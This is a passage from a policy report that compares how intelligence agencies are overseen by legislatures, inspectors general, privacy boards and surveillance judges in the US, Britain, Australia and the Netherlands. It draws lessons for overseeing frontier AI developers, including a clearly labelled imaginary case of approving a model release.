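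The committees have less power over money than these duties suggest. They authorise intelligence programmes, but separate appropriations committees fund them. The appropriations subcommittees responsible for intelligence spend most of their time on the 89% of the defence budget that goes to other things. The commission on the September 11 attacks called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and recommended that one committee both authorise and fund the programmes. Congress did not adopt this change, which would have taken power from the appropriators.

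On the most sensitive matters, agencies may brief only the "Gang of Eight": the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. This reduces leaks but leaves very few people to judge the information, often without help from their expert staff. Legislators later disagreed about what the CIA had told them about the harsh interrogations it carried out after 2001. Lester found that some were not sure whether the interrogations had already begun when the CIA briefed them. It was also unclear what a member who objected could have done.

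### Do legislators want to do this work?

Zegart attributes weak oversight partly to elections. Few people vote on how well their senator supervises the CIA, and few organised groups reward the effort. A member who spends hours in a secure room cannot tell voters what happened there. Congress has also made expertise harder to acquire by limiting how long members may serve on the intelligence committees, and its appropriators have kept control of the intelligence budget. On this view, better reports from the agencies would help little, because members would still have little reason to read them.

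The Senate partly addressed this in 2004 by abolishing its intelligence committee's eight-year term limit and giving each member money for a dedicated staff expert. The House committee still had its limit in 2018, when the Congressional Research Service compared the two. Term limits are meant to stop members from becoming too friendly with the agencies. Members who lack expertise can hire staff who have it, and experienced staff stay when members leave.

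Incentives are harder to fix. A scholar quoted by the Congressional Research Service counts five periods of energetic investigation since the 1970s, each following a scandal or an intelligence failure, with rather half-hearted checking in between. Zegart's argument explains this pattern well, but it may apply less to AI, because voters use the products and, as the Quinnipiac poll suggested, many want stricter rules. The expertise problem applies at least as much, since an AI model can change more in one congressional term than most spy agencies do.

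### The CIA resists the Senate

The Senate committee's study of CIA detention shows what legislators can do when they persist. Starting in 2009, its staff worked through more than six million pages of CIA documents and produced a study of about 6,700 pages. The committee published a redacted summary in December 2014.

According to *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight* (Gibson, 2017), the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the CIA's harsh interrogations were not an effective way to obtain intelligence and were far more brutal than the agency had told policymakers. It also found that the CIA had misled government lawyers and avoided oversight by Congress, the White House and its own inspector general. The committee's Republican members called the analysis flawed and rejected the claim that the CIA had actively misled policymakers. Former CIA officials maintained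 that the programme had worked.

The CIA controlled the conditions of the Senate's inquiry. It made Senate staff read the documents on computers in a building it leased, and about 900 documents disappeared from those computers in 2010. In early 2014 CIA employees searched the part of the network reserved for the staff, because they suspected the staff had obtained an internal CIA review without permission. The CIA's director at first dismissed the accusation about the search. In July the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the Senate's files, and the director apologised. A review board later recommended no punishment.

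The committee voted for publication, but it took another eight months while the committee, the CIA and the White House argued over what to remove. The Senate's rules let it publish secrets over the president's objection, but it has never done so.

The study came too late to stop the interrogations, which President Barack Obama had banned in 2009. But it helped persuade Congress to put strict limits on interrogation into law in 2015, which a later president cannot cancel alone. This may be the most that a review after the fact can achieve, and it took the staff of a powerful committee five years. Given the missing documents, an evaluator who reads a company's records on the company's own computers needs a separate copy, or at least a record of deletions that the company cannot alter.

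### Inspectors general inside the agencies

An inspector general is an official who investigates his or her own agency. Congress gave the CIA an independent one after the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the money to support Nicaraguan rebels. The CIA's inspector general must tell the congressional committees about significant problems and say whether the agency is correcting them. In 2010 Congress created a similar post in the office of the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies. It also provided for inspectors general at the NSA and several other military intelligence agencies.

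Inspectors general usually see far more than legislators do. John Helgerson, a former CIA inspector general, told Lester that his office had a unique legal right of access to every CIA site, employee and document. He used that access to review the interrogation programme while it was still running. His 2004 report described methods that nobody had authorised, including threatening a prisoner with a power drill. The CIA released an almost entirely blacked-out copy in 2008 and a much fuller version in 2009. In 2007 the CIA's director ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's office, which critics saw as an attempt to intimidate it.

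A complaint made in May 2025 shows how an agency can delay a warning without formally blocking it. An intelligence employee alleged that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. Gabbard denied wrongdoing. The acting inspector general found the first allegation not credible and could not assess the second.

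The employee then used a legal right to take the complaint to Congress, but first needed instructions from Gabbard's office on how to send it securely. The inspector general's office asked for those instructions at least once a month, according to *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026). Congressional leaders saw the complaint in February 2026, more than eight months after the employee filed it. They had to return it after reading it, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay*.

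Christopher Fox, the new inspector general, blamed the delay on the complicated classification, a government shutdown and staff changes. CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals* reports that he was previously an aide to Gabbard. AP's *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026) reports that Gabbard's office also warned the employee's lawyer that he could face criminal charges if he revealed classified information to legislators.

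The accused official's office controlled the only approved route to Congress, so the same procedure could have delayed a strong complaint for just as long as this one, which may well have been weak.

### Australia's inspector-general

Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an office dating from the 1980s, works outside the intelligence agencies and reviews several of them. The prime minister must consult the leader of the opposition before recommending a candidate, and each term can last up to five years. The government cannot dismiss an inspector-general just for an inconvenient report, because the law allows removal only on limited grounds such as misbehaviour or incapacity.

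Australia's inspector-general can start most inquiries without being asked. He or she can require witnesses to answer under oath, demand documents and enter an agency's premises after notifying its head, but cannot order an agency to change what it does. The parliamentary intelligence committee has historically examined the agencies' spending and administration but could not examine their operations, so the inspector-general has reviewed those.

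In 2011, for example, Australia's inspector-general, Vivienne Thom, reviewed the case of Mamdouh Habib, an Australian citizen who was arrested in Pakistan in 2001, moved to Egypt and later held at Guantanamo Bay. Habib said that he had been tortured in Egypt and that Australian officials had been involved. Thom examined the agencies' secret records and questioned officials. She found no evidence that Australians had arranged his transfer to Egypt, but she concluded that ASIO, the domestic security service, should have asked how he would be treated before it supplied information that interrogators might use. She recommended an apology to his wife, whom officials had not kept properly informed.

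The government published an unclassified version of the report, which gave the public a reasonably clear account from someone who had read the files and had no obvious interest in either side. However, it came ten years after the events, and the inspector-general could not question the Egyptian officials who knew the most.

An American inspector general works in the agency every day and so is more likely to hear about a problem early. Australia's inspector-general is more distant from the agencies but can compare them. Comparison would be especially useful for AI developers, since an inspector who visited all of them could tell whether a precaution that one company calls impractical is routine at another.

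### A small board examines telephone records

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has five members, no more than three from the same party. They serve six-year terms, and only the chair works full time. In 2023 the board had 25 staff and a budget of $12.3 million, according to Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*. It was responsible for reviewing counterterrorism work on which the government had spent an estimated $175 billion in 2018.

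The board can see classified documents and question officials, and it can complain to the head of an agency that refuses. To obtain documents from a private company, it has to ask the attorney general to issue a subpoena. It must publish its reports as far as secrecy law allows.

Its best-known work followed a leak in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Officials defended the programme as essential, pointed out that judges had repeatedly approved it, and claimed that it had stopped terrorist attacks. Outsiders could not check that last claim.

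The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board studied the classified cases that officials offered as proof that the bulk collection of telephone records worked. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. According to PolicyRisk's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, a majority of the board also found the programme illegal and recommended ending it. Two members disagreed with the legal conclusion. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection and left the records with the telephone companies.

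The board deserves only part of the credit, since a panel appointed by Obama had already recommended a similar change and a federal appeals court ruled against the programme shortly before Congress acted. But the board gave legislators a detailed public account that they badly needed, written by people who had seen the secret evidence and did not work for the NSA.

The board had not exposed the programme itself, though. It had gone for years without enough members to operate, and its first full-time chair took office only days before Snowden's revelations. The phone-records case therefore supports giving a small body full access, but it does not show that such a body will raise the alarm on its own.

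The board's later work was less impressive. Critics, including one of its own members, said it should have tried to get its report on XKeyscore, an NSA search tool, declassified. When Just Security published its article, the board had issued only eight public reports on counterterrorism programmes, plus four follow-up assessments.

### The removals of 2025

President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general in January 2025, days after returning to office. An official told them in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal. Eight of the inspectors general sued, including the one for the Defense Department, which contains about half of the intelligence agencies.

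In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, in a ruling quoted by CBS News. She still refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general, because he could give the required notice and dismiss them again a month later. She postponed their claim for back pay until the Supreme Court had decided a related case. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general and his administration had put a hold on funding for the council that coordinates their work.

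Trump also removed the privacy board's three Democrats in early 2025. That left one member, Beth Williams, a Republican who had served in his first administration. The board needs three members to conduct official business. With only one, it could not open or close projects, The Record reported, but its staff could continue work already approved.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was illegal, but an appeals court suspended that ruling in July. The appeals court said that the president can dismiss such officials unless a law explicitly limits that power, and that the law creating the board does not, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated*.

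The appeal then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On June 29, 2026, the court ruled six to three that Congress could not limit the president's power to dismiss the FTC's members. Lawyers for LeBlanc and Felten argued their appeal in November. They said Congress had shown it wanted an independent board when it moved the board out of the president's office (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

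The board continues to publish under rules that its members adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum. In April 2026, shortly before Congress was due to vote on renewing Section 702, PCLOB issued its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Section 702 lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including messages that Americans send them. The staff found that the programme remained valuable and that the FBI had become much better at following the rules on searching for Americans' messages. They also worried that agents had become too reluctant to make legitimate searches.

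The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) praises the board's report as a rich source of information about how the law works. Civil liberties groups dismissed it as the product of one hostile member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Even if the staff got their facts right, readers could not weigh the report's conclusions against published dissents, as they could in 2014, because the board had only one member left.

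### What the Supreme Court left for an AI regulator

The *Slaughter* ruling affects any federal body Congress might create to oversee AI companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the court held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, including by writing binding rules or suing companies. Congress probably can no longer protect members of a commission with such powers from dismissal. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its history.

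If an AI regulator could block a release, the president could therefore probably fire its leaders over a single decision. A body that only inspected and reported might have a better claim to protection from removal, because it would not enforce anything, but the court has not settled that. This is awkward for supporters of strong regulation, because giving a regulator more power over companies would probably make it less independent of the White House.

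Congress could still make a commission harder to control politically. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or votes from both parties, before a commission can act. But a quorum rule can backfire, as the privacy board shows, because a president who dislikes a commission's work can stop it by firing enough members. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the remaining members finish inquiries and allowing each member to publish a dissent.

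Reviewers could also sit outside the executive branch. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, already audits some intelligence activities, and the president cannot dismiss its head. If Congress gave it the authority, it could inspect AI companies' security, and another agency could then decide what to do about its findings. The president also cannot dismiss state regulators in California and New York.

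### Can there be too many overseers?

Congress tends to add another overseer after each scandal, and Gibson argues that this makes oversight worse. He draws on principal-agent theory, which economists use to study what happens when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose work it cannot fully observe. Intelligence agencies know far more about their work than their overseers do. When there are several overseers, an agency can take its case to the most sympathetic one, and each overseer has a reason to leave the hard work of checking to the others.

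Gibson gives the example of the Department of Homeland Security, which reportedly answered to 108 congressional committees and subcommittees. Paul Rosenzweig, a former official there, told him that "a person with twelve bosses really has none". Rosenzweig said that the hearings took enormous amounts of time, and that the department could keep asking different committees until it got the answer it wanted.

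Defenders of overlapping oversight argue that several committees bring different knowledge, and that the House and Senate can check each other's conclusions. Congress once concentrated its oversight of nuclear energy in a single joint committee, which many considered among the most powerful in Congress. But the committee both promoted nuclear policy and oversaw the agency responsible for carrying it out. Congress abolished it in 1977, partly because of that conflict.

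The CIA's detention programme offers evidence both for and against having several overseers. Several bodies were supposed to oversee the CIA, and the abuses happened anyway. But the inspector general reported on the interrogations years before the Senate did, and a later inspector general confirmed that CIA employees had searched the Senate's files. A single overseer would have been easier to mislead, and easier to disable by dismissing one person.

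Having several overseers therefore seems worthwhile if they do different jobs, but mostly wastes time if they do the same one. AI companies already face something like the arrangement Gibson criticises. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had to deal with California, 15 other state attorneys general, the FTC, the European Commission, METR and its own safety committee. But before the attack, no outsider had the job of regularly checking that the monitors were running. One lead inspector could do that and share the results with the other overseers.

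### What AI companies could borrow

The published proposals that use these models concern the government's own AI and affect companies only indirectly. Just Security's article proposes a stronger version of the privacy board to review AI used for national security, with full-time members, technical advisers and the power to subpoena the private firms that build the government's systems. Deeks would require the president or a cabinet member to sign a written determination before an agency used an especially dangerous AI system, and then to notify Congress. The application to frontier developers below is this report's own analysis.

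**Cleared reviewers.** Staff with security clearances could examine a developer's defences and attack methods without making them public. Judging by the privacy board, such a body can be small if it has good access. But whoever grants the clearances can also exclude a reviewer, so a government that wanted to treat one company gently or another harshly could influence the review without changing the law. Letting excluded reviewers appeal to an independent panel would help.

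**A duty to report.** Developers could be required to keep a regulator fully and currently informed, including about significant plans, as intelligence agencies must keep Congress informed. OpenAI would have had to describe its hacking tests before running them. It would also have had to report the suspicious activity that its staff traced to the tests in June, before anyone outside had been harmed. The regulator would need to define "significant", or companies would overwhelm it with trivial reports.

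Deeks's signed determination could work in a company too. A named executive would sign a statement explaining what a risky test or internal deployment was for, which safeguards were running and why the benefits outweighed the danger. Executives would find it hard to sign one for a test with no monitors. The statement would also give investigators a clear record of who approved what.

An employee who wants to warn a regulator about poor security may have to reveal trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, so they need a secure channel. The complaint about Gabbard shows why the employer should not control that channel. The regulator should run it, accept reports from any employee or contractor, and tell them within a fixed time how to send sensitive material. SB 53 protects some employees who report to the authorities, but it does not provide such a channel.

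The reviewers could write a full report for the regulator and the company's directors, a version for other developers that described weaknesses they might share, and a public version. The public version should list the subjects of the withheld sections, including any that the reviewers have dropped since the last report, because ordinary readers could not otherwise notice that a secret subject had been dropped. Senator Ron Wyden (2026) complained that the 2026 report on Section 702 omitted a secret legal interpretation that the board had covered in the classified part of its 2023 report. He could notice the omission because he sits on the Senate intelligence committee.

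Someone also has to enforce publication deadlines. The government had until September 13, 2026 to release or summarise a surveillance court's ruling from March. It had not done so by late October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, although the Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee had both asked for it. A law on AI companies could let the reviewer publish automatically once a deadline passed, unless a judge agreed to a delay.

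The internal teams that the White House Accord requires will report to a committee of the company's own board. An inspector general reports to Congress as well as to the agency's leaders, so those leaders cannot keep a bad finding to themselves. The accord could be improved by requiring a company's team to send serious findings to a regulator, and requiring the company to give the regulator notice and reasons if it dismisses the team's leader. The 2025 dismissals of inspectors general show that a notice requirement alone is weak protection, so the law should also say what happens when a company ignores it, for example that the dismissal has no effect.

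### What does not carry over

Congress funds intelligence agencies and can cut a programme it dislikes, whereas a frontier developer gets most of its money from customers and investors. The government can refuse to buy the developer's models, but losing those sales would hurt a company with $50 billion in revenue much less than losing its budget would hurt the CIA. An overseer of companies therefore needs the power to impose fines or halt an activity, because it can't rely on control of funding as Congress can.

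Unlike the NSA, a company can also threaten to move to another country to escape its overseers. But moving thousands of staff and several data centres would be slow, and export controls might prevent a developer from taking its most advanced technology abroad. Moving between American states is easier, which is one reason federal rules would be harder to avoid than California's.

Unlike intelligence agencies, AI companies also have owners and commercial rivals. Agencies compete for money and influence, but they don't sell competing products. A company may lose sales if it delays a model, and a leaked inspection report could show a competitor how to copy the model. Inspectors would need rules against moving straight to a competitor, and companies would have a fair claim to damages if the government carelessly revealed a trade secret.

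In other ways, companies are easier to hold to account than intelligence agencies. People who think an agency has wronged them often cannot sue, because the evidence is secret. California could sue OpenAI within months of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI cannot classify its documents to keep them from the court.

However, companies have constitutional rights that agencies lack, including First Amendment limits on the government's power to make them speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A requirement to report stolen weights or failed safety tests seems easier to defend, because it covers facts rather than a company's position on a controversial subject. The requirement should be even easier to defend if the reports are confidential and go to a regulator.

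The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches also protect business premises. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. It has made exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun sales, but AI development is not yet one of them. So Congress could not simply give an AI inspector the Australian inspector-general's power to enter. If a developer refused entry, the inspector would normally need a warrant, which a judge could issue without evidence of a crime if the inspection followed a reasonable, neutral plan.

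## Approval before the act: judges who authorise surveillance

Several democracies require an outside body to approve the most intrusive surveillance before it begins, because a later review cannot give people back their privacy once officers have listened to their calls. The same reasoning applies to AI decisions that are hard to undo, above all publishing a model's weights. Britain, the United States and the Netherlands have each tried prior approval of surveillance by judges or former judges.

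### Britain's double lock

When MI5, Britain's domestic security service, wants to read a suspect's messages, it applies to a minister, usually the Home Secretary. The minister must conclude that the interception is necessary for a purpose listed in law, such as national security, and proportionate to what the agency hopes to learn. The minister must also consider whether the agency could reasonably get the information less intrusively. A Judicial Commissioner must approve the minister's decision before the warrant can take effect, and this two-step approval is known as the "double lock". Under the law's *Part 8 Oversight arrangements* (2023), the prime minister appoints the commissioners from people who hold or have held high judicial office.

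The commissioner reads the same application as the minister and can demand more information. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires commissioners to apply the principles of judicial review to the minister's conclusions about whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate. Under those principles, a court asks whether an official decided lawfully and rationally, not whether the judge would have made the same decision.

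That wording left room for a very mild check. In 2018 the commissioners said they would go further, according to Computer Weekly's *Regulator takes tougher line than expected on surveillance warrants*. They would examine for themselves whether a warrant was necessary and proportionate, but would give ministers "a very wide margin of judgment" on the aims of foreign policy and national security. A commissioner might therefore ask whether MI5 needs to tap a particular phone, but would be unlikely to question whether a foreign state is a threat.

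A commissioner who refuses approval must give written reasons. The minister can then drop the warrant or refer it to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who heads the system. That judge's refusal is final under the act. An ordinary warrant lasts six months and can be renewed only with fresh approval.

In an emergency, the minister can issue a warrant immediately. The government's *Interception of communications code of practice* gives the example of a suspected arms dealer who will arrive within 24 hours and stay for two days. A commissioner must review an urgent warrant within three working days, and it expires after five unless the minister renews it. If the commissioner refuses, the agency must stop the surveillance as soon as it reasonably can, and the commissioner can order it to destroy what it collected. The minister cannot appeal that refusal, which makes the urgent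 route riskier when the case for a warrant is weak.

Inspectors later check what agencies did with their warrants. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the commissioner's office oversees about 600 public bodies and carried out 393 inspections in 2024. It is building a system that will let the commissioners who review warrants flag one for inspectors, so a judge who doubts an agency's promise could have inspectors check whether the agency kept it.

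The system's independence has limits. The Home Secretary, who signs many of the warrants, also sets IPCO's budget, and cut it by about 4% to £15.31 million for 2025–26. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to show the commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. The commissioner did not get them until September 2024.

### The American court and its outside advocates

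The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which dates from 1978, consists of federal judges chosen by the Chief Justice. For an ordinary wiretap, they decide whether there is probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent.

For most of the court's history, only the government's lawyers appeared before it. Police also apply for search warrants without telling the suspect, but a defendant can challenge the warrant at trial. Most targets of intelligence surveillance never learn of it, so nobody argues their side.

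Congress partly changed this in 2015, after Edward Snowden's disclosures, by creating a group of security-cleared outside advocates. The court should normally appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question. In 2025, for example, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the court asked advocates how the government's legal arguments about counternarcotics surveillance would affect the government's wider programme. Routine applications about a single suspect still usually go ahead without an advocate.

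The court sometimes refuses requests. In January 2025 it refused to allow a surveillance technique because the proposed use did not meet legal requirements. ODNI (2025) published a redacted version of the opinion six months later.

### The Dutch board that refuses more often

In the Netherlands, a minister also decides first, and a three-member board, the TIB, then reviews the decision. Two members have long judicial experience and the third is a technical expert. They check whether the method is necessary, proportionate, as targeted as possible and the least intrusive one that would work, and whether the request meets the law's formal requirements. If the board refuses, the agency may not proceed.

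The TIB refused 206 of 4,615 requests in 2025, or 4.5%. More than a quarter of the refusals involving the civilian intelligence agency resulted from carelessness, such as missing information. The board partly attributes this to the agency doing fewer internal legal checks. Other refusals concerned more serious questions, such as plans to use intrusive methods on people who posed no threat in order to learn about someone who did.

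Ministers wanted the agencies to act faster against countries with offensive cyber programmes, particularly Russia and China. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 replaced some of the board's prior approvals in such cases with binding supervision by a second body, the CTIVD, during and after an operation. It also let ministers appeal to the country's highest administrative court when the board refused approval.

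The change was slow to work because the CTIVD lacked offices and staff. It took until October 2025 for the CTIVD to be able to supervise nearly all of the new law, and the TIB would not approve operations that the CTIVD could not supervise. The agencies therefore had to wait more than a year before they could fully use some of their new powers. A government that replaces approval with continuing supervision needs to have the supervisors in place first.

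The right of appeal also added work, because the board now covers every legal point in its decisions under the temporary law in case a minister appeals. In *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025), a letter to parliament, ministers complained that a few rulings had taken more than four weeks and suggested a legal deadline. The TIB replied that the delays affected a limited number of operations under the temporary law and no other requests. TIB (2025) had reported no delays for 2024. In 2025, the board dealt with about 96% of requests within a week of the minister's permission.

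So the complaint about delay was justified for a few difficult cases but not for the whole system. The right to appeal has also been useful. In the only appeal so far, the court overturned a refusal because the board had misunderstood what the minister had authorised.

### What approval rates can show

The latest figures make the three systems look very different.

| Body and year | Applications | Changed or questioned | Refused |
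|---|---|---|---|
| British commissioners, 2024 | About 7,200 | 93 questioned | 13 |
| US court, 2025, final applications for electronic surveillance | 250 | 8 modified | 0 |
| US court, 2025, proposed applications for surveillance or searches | 257 | 82 modified, 15 refused in part | 3 |
| Dutch board, 2025 | 4,615 | Nearly 70% of refused requests approved after changes | 206 at first, 60 in the end |

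The British total covers the categories for which IPCO reports both the applications a commissioner considered and the refusals. The two American rows describe largely the same cases at different stages. The government must normally send the court a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision, and it often changes or withdraws the draft after hearing the court's concerns. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) counts final applications and reports that the court approved every request for electronic surveillance. The courts count from the draft stage and report that only 61% went through unchanged.

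Congress has required the foreign intelligence surveillance courts to publish their own figures since 2015, according to *Activities of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts for 2024*. Without these figures, the court would appear to approve surveillance applications without scrutiny.

A high approval rate can mean that judges defer to the agencies, or that the agencies don't request what they know a judge will refuse. Substantial changes to drafts help to distinguish the two, but a count of modifications could include both shortening a wiretap by a month and correcting a misspelled name. The reasons for refusals also help, because a board that objects only to paperwork may be missing bigger problems.

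Dutch approvals usually last three months, so the board can also check what an agency promised against what it found. The board has warned that intercepting internet cables has so far produced too little relevant information for the amount of data collected, and it considers this when an agency asks for a renewal. A more direct test would be to give a second judge a random sample of old applications without the first judge's decisions. None of the three bodies appears to publish such a test.

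On this evidence, the Dutch board is not a rubber stamp, and the American court changes a good deal of what it is sent before approving it. The British system is harder to judge. Most of the 93 applications that commissioners questioned were approved after the agency supplied more information or revised them, but IPCO does not report how much the applications changed.

### Carter Page and the facts the court never saw

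These figures do not measure the accuracy of the applications. In 2016 and 2017 the FBI obtained four orders to surveil Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. FBI policy required every factual statement in such an application to be "scrupulously accurate".

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) found at least 17 significant errors or omissions, which together made the evidence for probable cause look "stronger than was actually the case", as quoted by The Daily Wire. For instance, the FBI had not told the court that Carter Page had been an approved contact of another American agency and had told that agency about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. A judge who knew this might have seen some of those dealings as innocent.

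National Review reported that the inspector general found no evidence the FBI had opened its Russia investigation for political reasons. But FBI agents had given wrong or incomplete information to the Justice Department lawyers who prepared the applications. Discovering this took an investigator with access to the FBI's own records, because neither the judges nor an outside advocate could have found it by reading the file.

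The inspector general then sampled 29 other applications. Gordon (2020) reported that the FBI could not find the supporting files for four of them, and that the other 25 all contained errors or poorly supported facts. The sample shows that the FBI's fact-checking was poor, which the court's approval rate had not revealed. It does not show that the court approved 29 unjustified wiretaps, because the Justice Department later considered only a few of the errors material.

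British agencies must disclose anything that might undermine their case for a warrant, but the commissioners still depend on the agencies' honesty. IPCO's *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court* (2026) concerned false evidence that MI5 gave to a court and a tribunal, though not in a warrant application. Anyone who approves AI releases would need a source of information besides the company seeking approval.

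### An invented example: Model A

*No country has a commissioner for AI releases. The following case is imaginary, including its deadlines, and adapts the British procedure.*

A company wants to sell access to Model A, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. That ability crosses a danger threshold in the company's safety framework, so the company needs approval.

**The application.** A named executive applies to the government's AI testing agency, which takes the minister's place. The company can't fill that role itself. British commissioners give ministers some leeway because ministers answer to parliament, and a company with a product to sell has not earned the same leeway. It files:

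- all its test results for dangerous abilities, including unfavourable ones
- a description of its safeguards and a record of every serious attempt to defeat them
- its plans for protecting the weights, choosing customers and withdrawing the model if necessary
- written objections from staff, and anything else that weakens its case

Outside evaluators send their reports straight to the agency, so the company cannot edit them.

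The agency has ten working days to answer two questions. Do the safeguards bring the risk below a limit set in public rules? Would a narrower release provide most of the benefit with less risk? Necessity would be a poor test, because hardly any commercial product is necessary. The agency answers yes to the first question and no to the second, and approves the release.

The commissioner has five working days to decide whether the evidence supports those answers. She can question the company and the agency, consult technical experts and hear a security-cleared advocate argue against the release, but she does not repeat the tests. She notices that the company tested its safeguards almost entirely in English, although it plans to sell the model worldwide, so she refuses approval and gives written reasons.

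The company or the agency could refer the refusal to the chief commissioner, who would have another five working days to decide. The company instead tests more languages, finds a weakness and fixes it. The commissioner approves the second application. Her approval lasts six months and covers one set of weights, identified by a digital fingerprint, with the listed safeguards. If she had missed her deadline, the company could have asked a court to order a decision, but it could not have treated her silence as approval.

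**The urgent route.** If criminals had begun attacking hospitals through an unknown flaw while the application was pending, the agency could have let the hospitals' security teams use Model A immediately on the company's servers. The commissioner would have reviewed that decision within three working days and could have ended the access. A competitor's launch would not count as an emergency. The urgent route could not cover the publication of weights, because a refusal three days later could not undo it.

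Two months after the release, inspectors check that the fingerprint matches and that the safeguards have been running. They also search the company's records for test results missing from the application. If they find one that could have changed the decision, the approval is suspended until the commissioner has reconsidered the case.

The inspection is probably the most important part of this procedure, because a company that expects someone to read its test records has a strong reason to disclose a bad result at the start.

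### What surveillance judges have that an AI commissioner would lack

Judges who authorise surveillance have a settled legal test, and courts have argued for decades about what "necessary" and "proportionate" mean when the state reads private messages. There is no comparable agreement on how much risk from an AI model is too much. Companies' own frameworks could not supply that standard, because a company could get easier treatment by weakening its rules. The law would need to set a minimum.

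Judges who authorise surveillance can also compare each request with many similar ones. The Dutch board considers nearly 100 requests a week, so its members soon learn what an ordinary request looks like. An AI commissioner might see only a few dozen applications a year, many of them for models with new abilities. Publishing the reasons for each decision, without details that would help an attacker, would at least let later commissioners and companies learn from earlier cases.

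A surveillance judge approves a fairly clear act, because a warrant usually specifies a target, a method and a period. An AI release is harder to define. It can be a preview for 20 customers, an updated version, a weaker filter or a new tool that lets an old model run programs. Companies would wait constantly if every change needed a commissioner's approval, but if only new models needed it, a company could make an approved model much more dangerous without further approval.

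Surveillance law offers two partial solutions. British judges consider only the more intrusive methods, while officials handle most of the roughly 346,000 authorisations a year for communications data, such as who called whom. The Dutch temporary law lets agencies add a target's new phone or device to an approved operation without a new request, under the CTIVD's supervision. Similarly, an AI company could make small updates without new approval and report them to inspectors. It would need new approval for any change that weakened a safeguard or significantly raised the model's score on a test of dangerous abilities.

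### How would anyone catch internal deployment?

A rule requiring approval for internal deployment would depend on the company to apply, since outsiders rarely know when it starts using a model.

Wiretaps have a safeguard against this, because an agency often needs help from a telephone company, which can ask to see the warrant. The safeguard is imperfect, since American telegraph companies handed over telegrams without warrants for decades. A cloud provider could likewise ask to see an approval before it ran a very large model for a developer. But this would not work for a developer that owns its data centres, such as Google.

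Requiring an application after events that leave records would be more reliable. These could include the end of a training run above a certain size, a test result that crosses a danger threshold, or the first time staff connect a model to the internet or let it work on its successor. Inspectors could compare the company's applications with its computing records and test logs. A large training run uses too much hardware and electricity to hide easily from inspectors who can examine both. Employees could also report undeclared models.

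No commissioner could approve every internal use of an AI model separately. Britain deals with a similar problem through class warrants, which each cover a category of large personal datasets. Commissioners considered 90 of these warrants in 2024 and refused one. A class approval for AI might let staff use a model for programming as long as its monitors were running and it had no internet access. A hacking test with the model's safeguards removed would need its own application.

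Even so, a commissioner might well have relied on a promise to run the monitors and approved the OpenAI tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Inspections would therefore need to back up approval of internal use.
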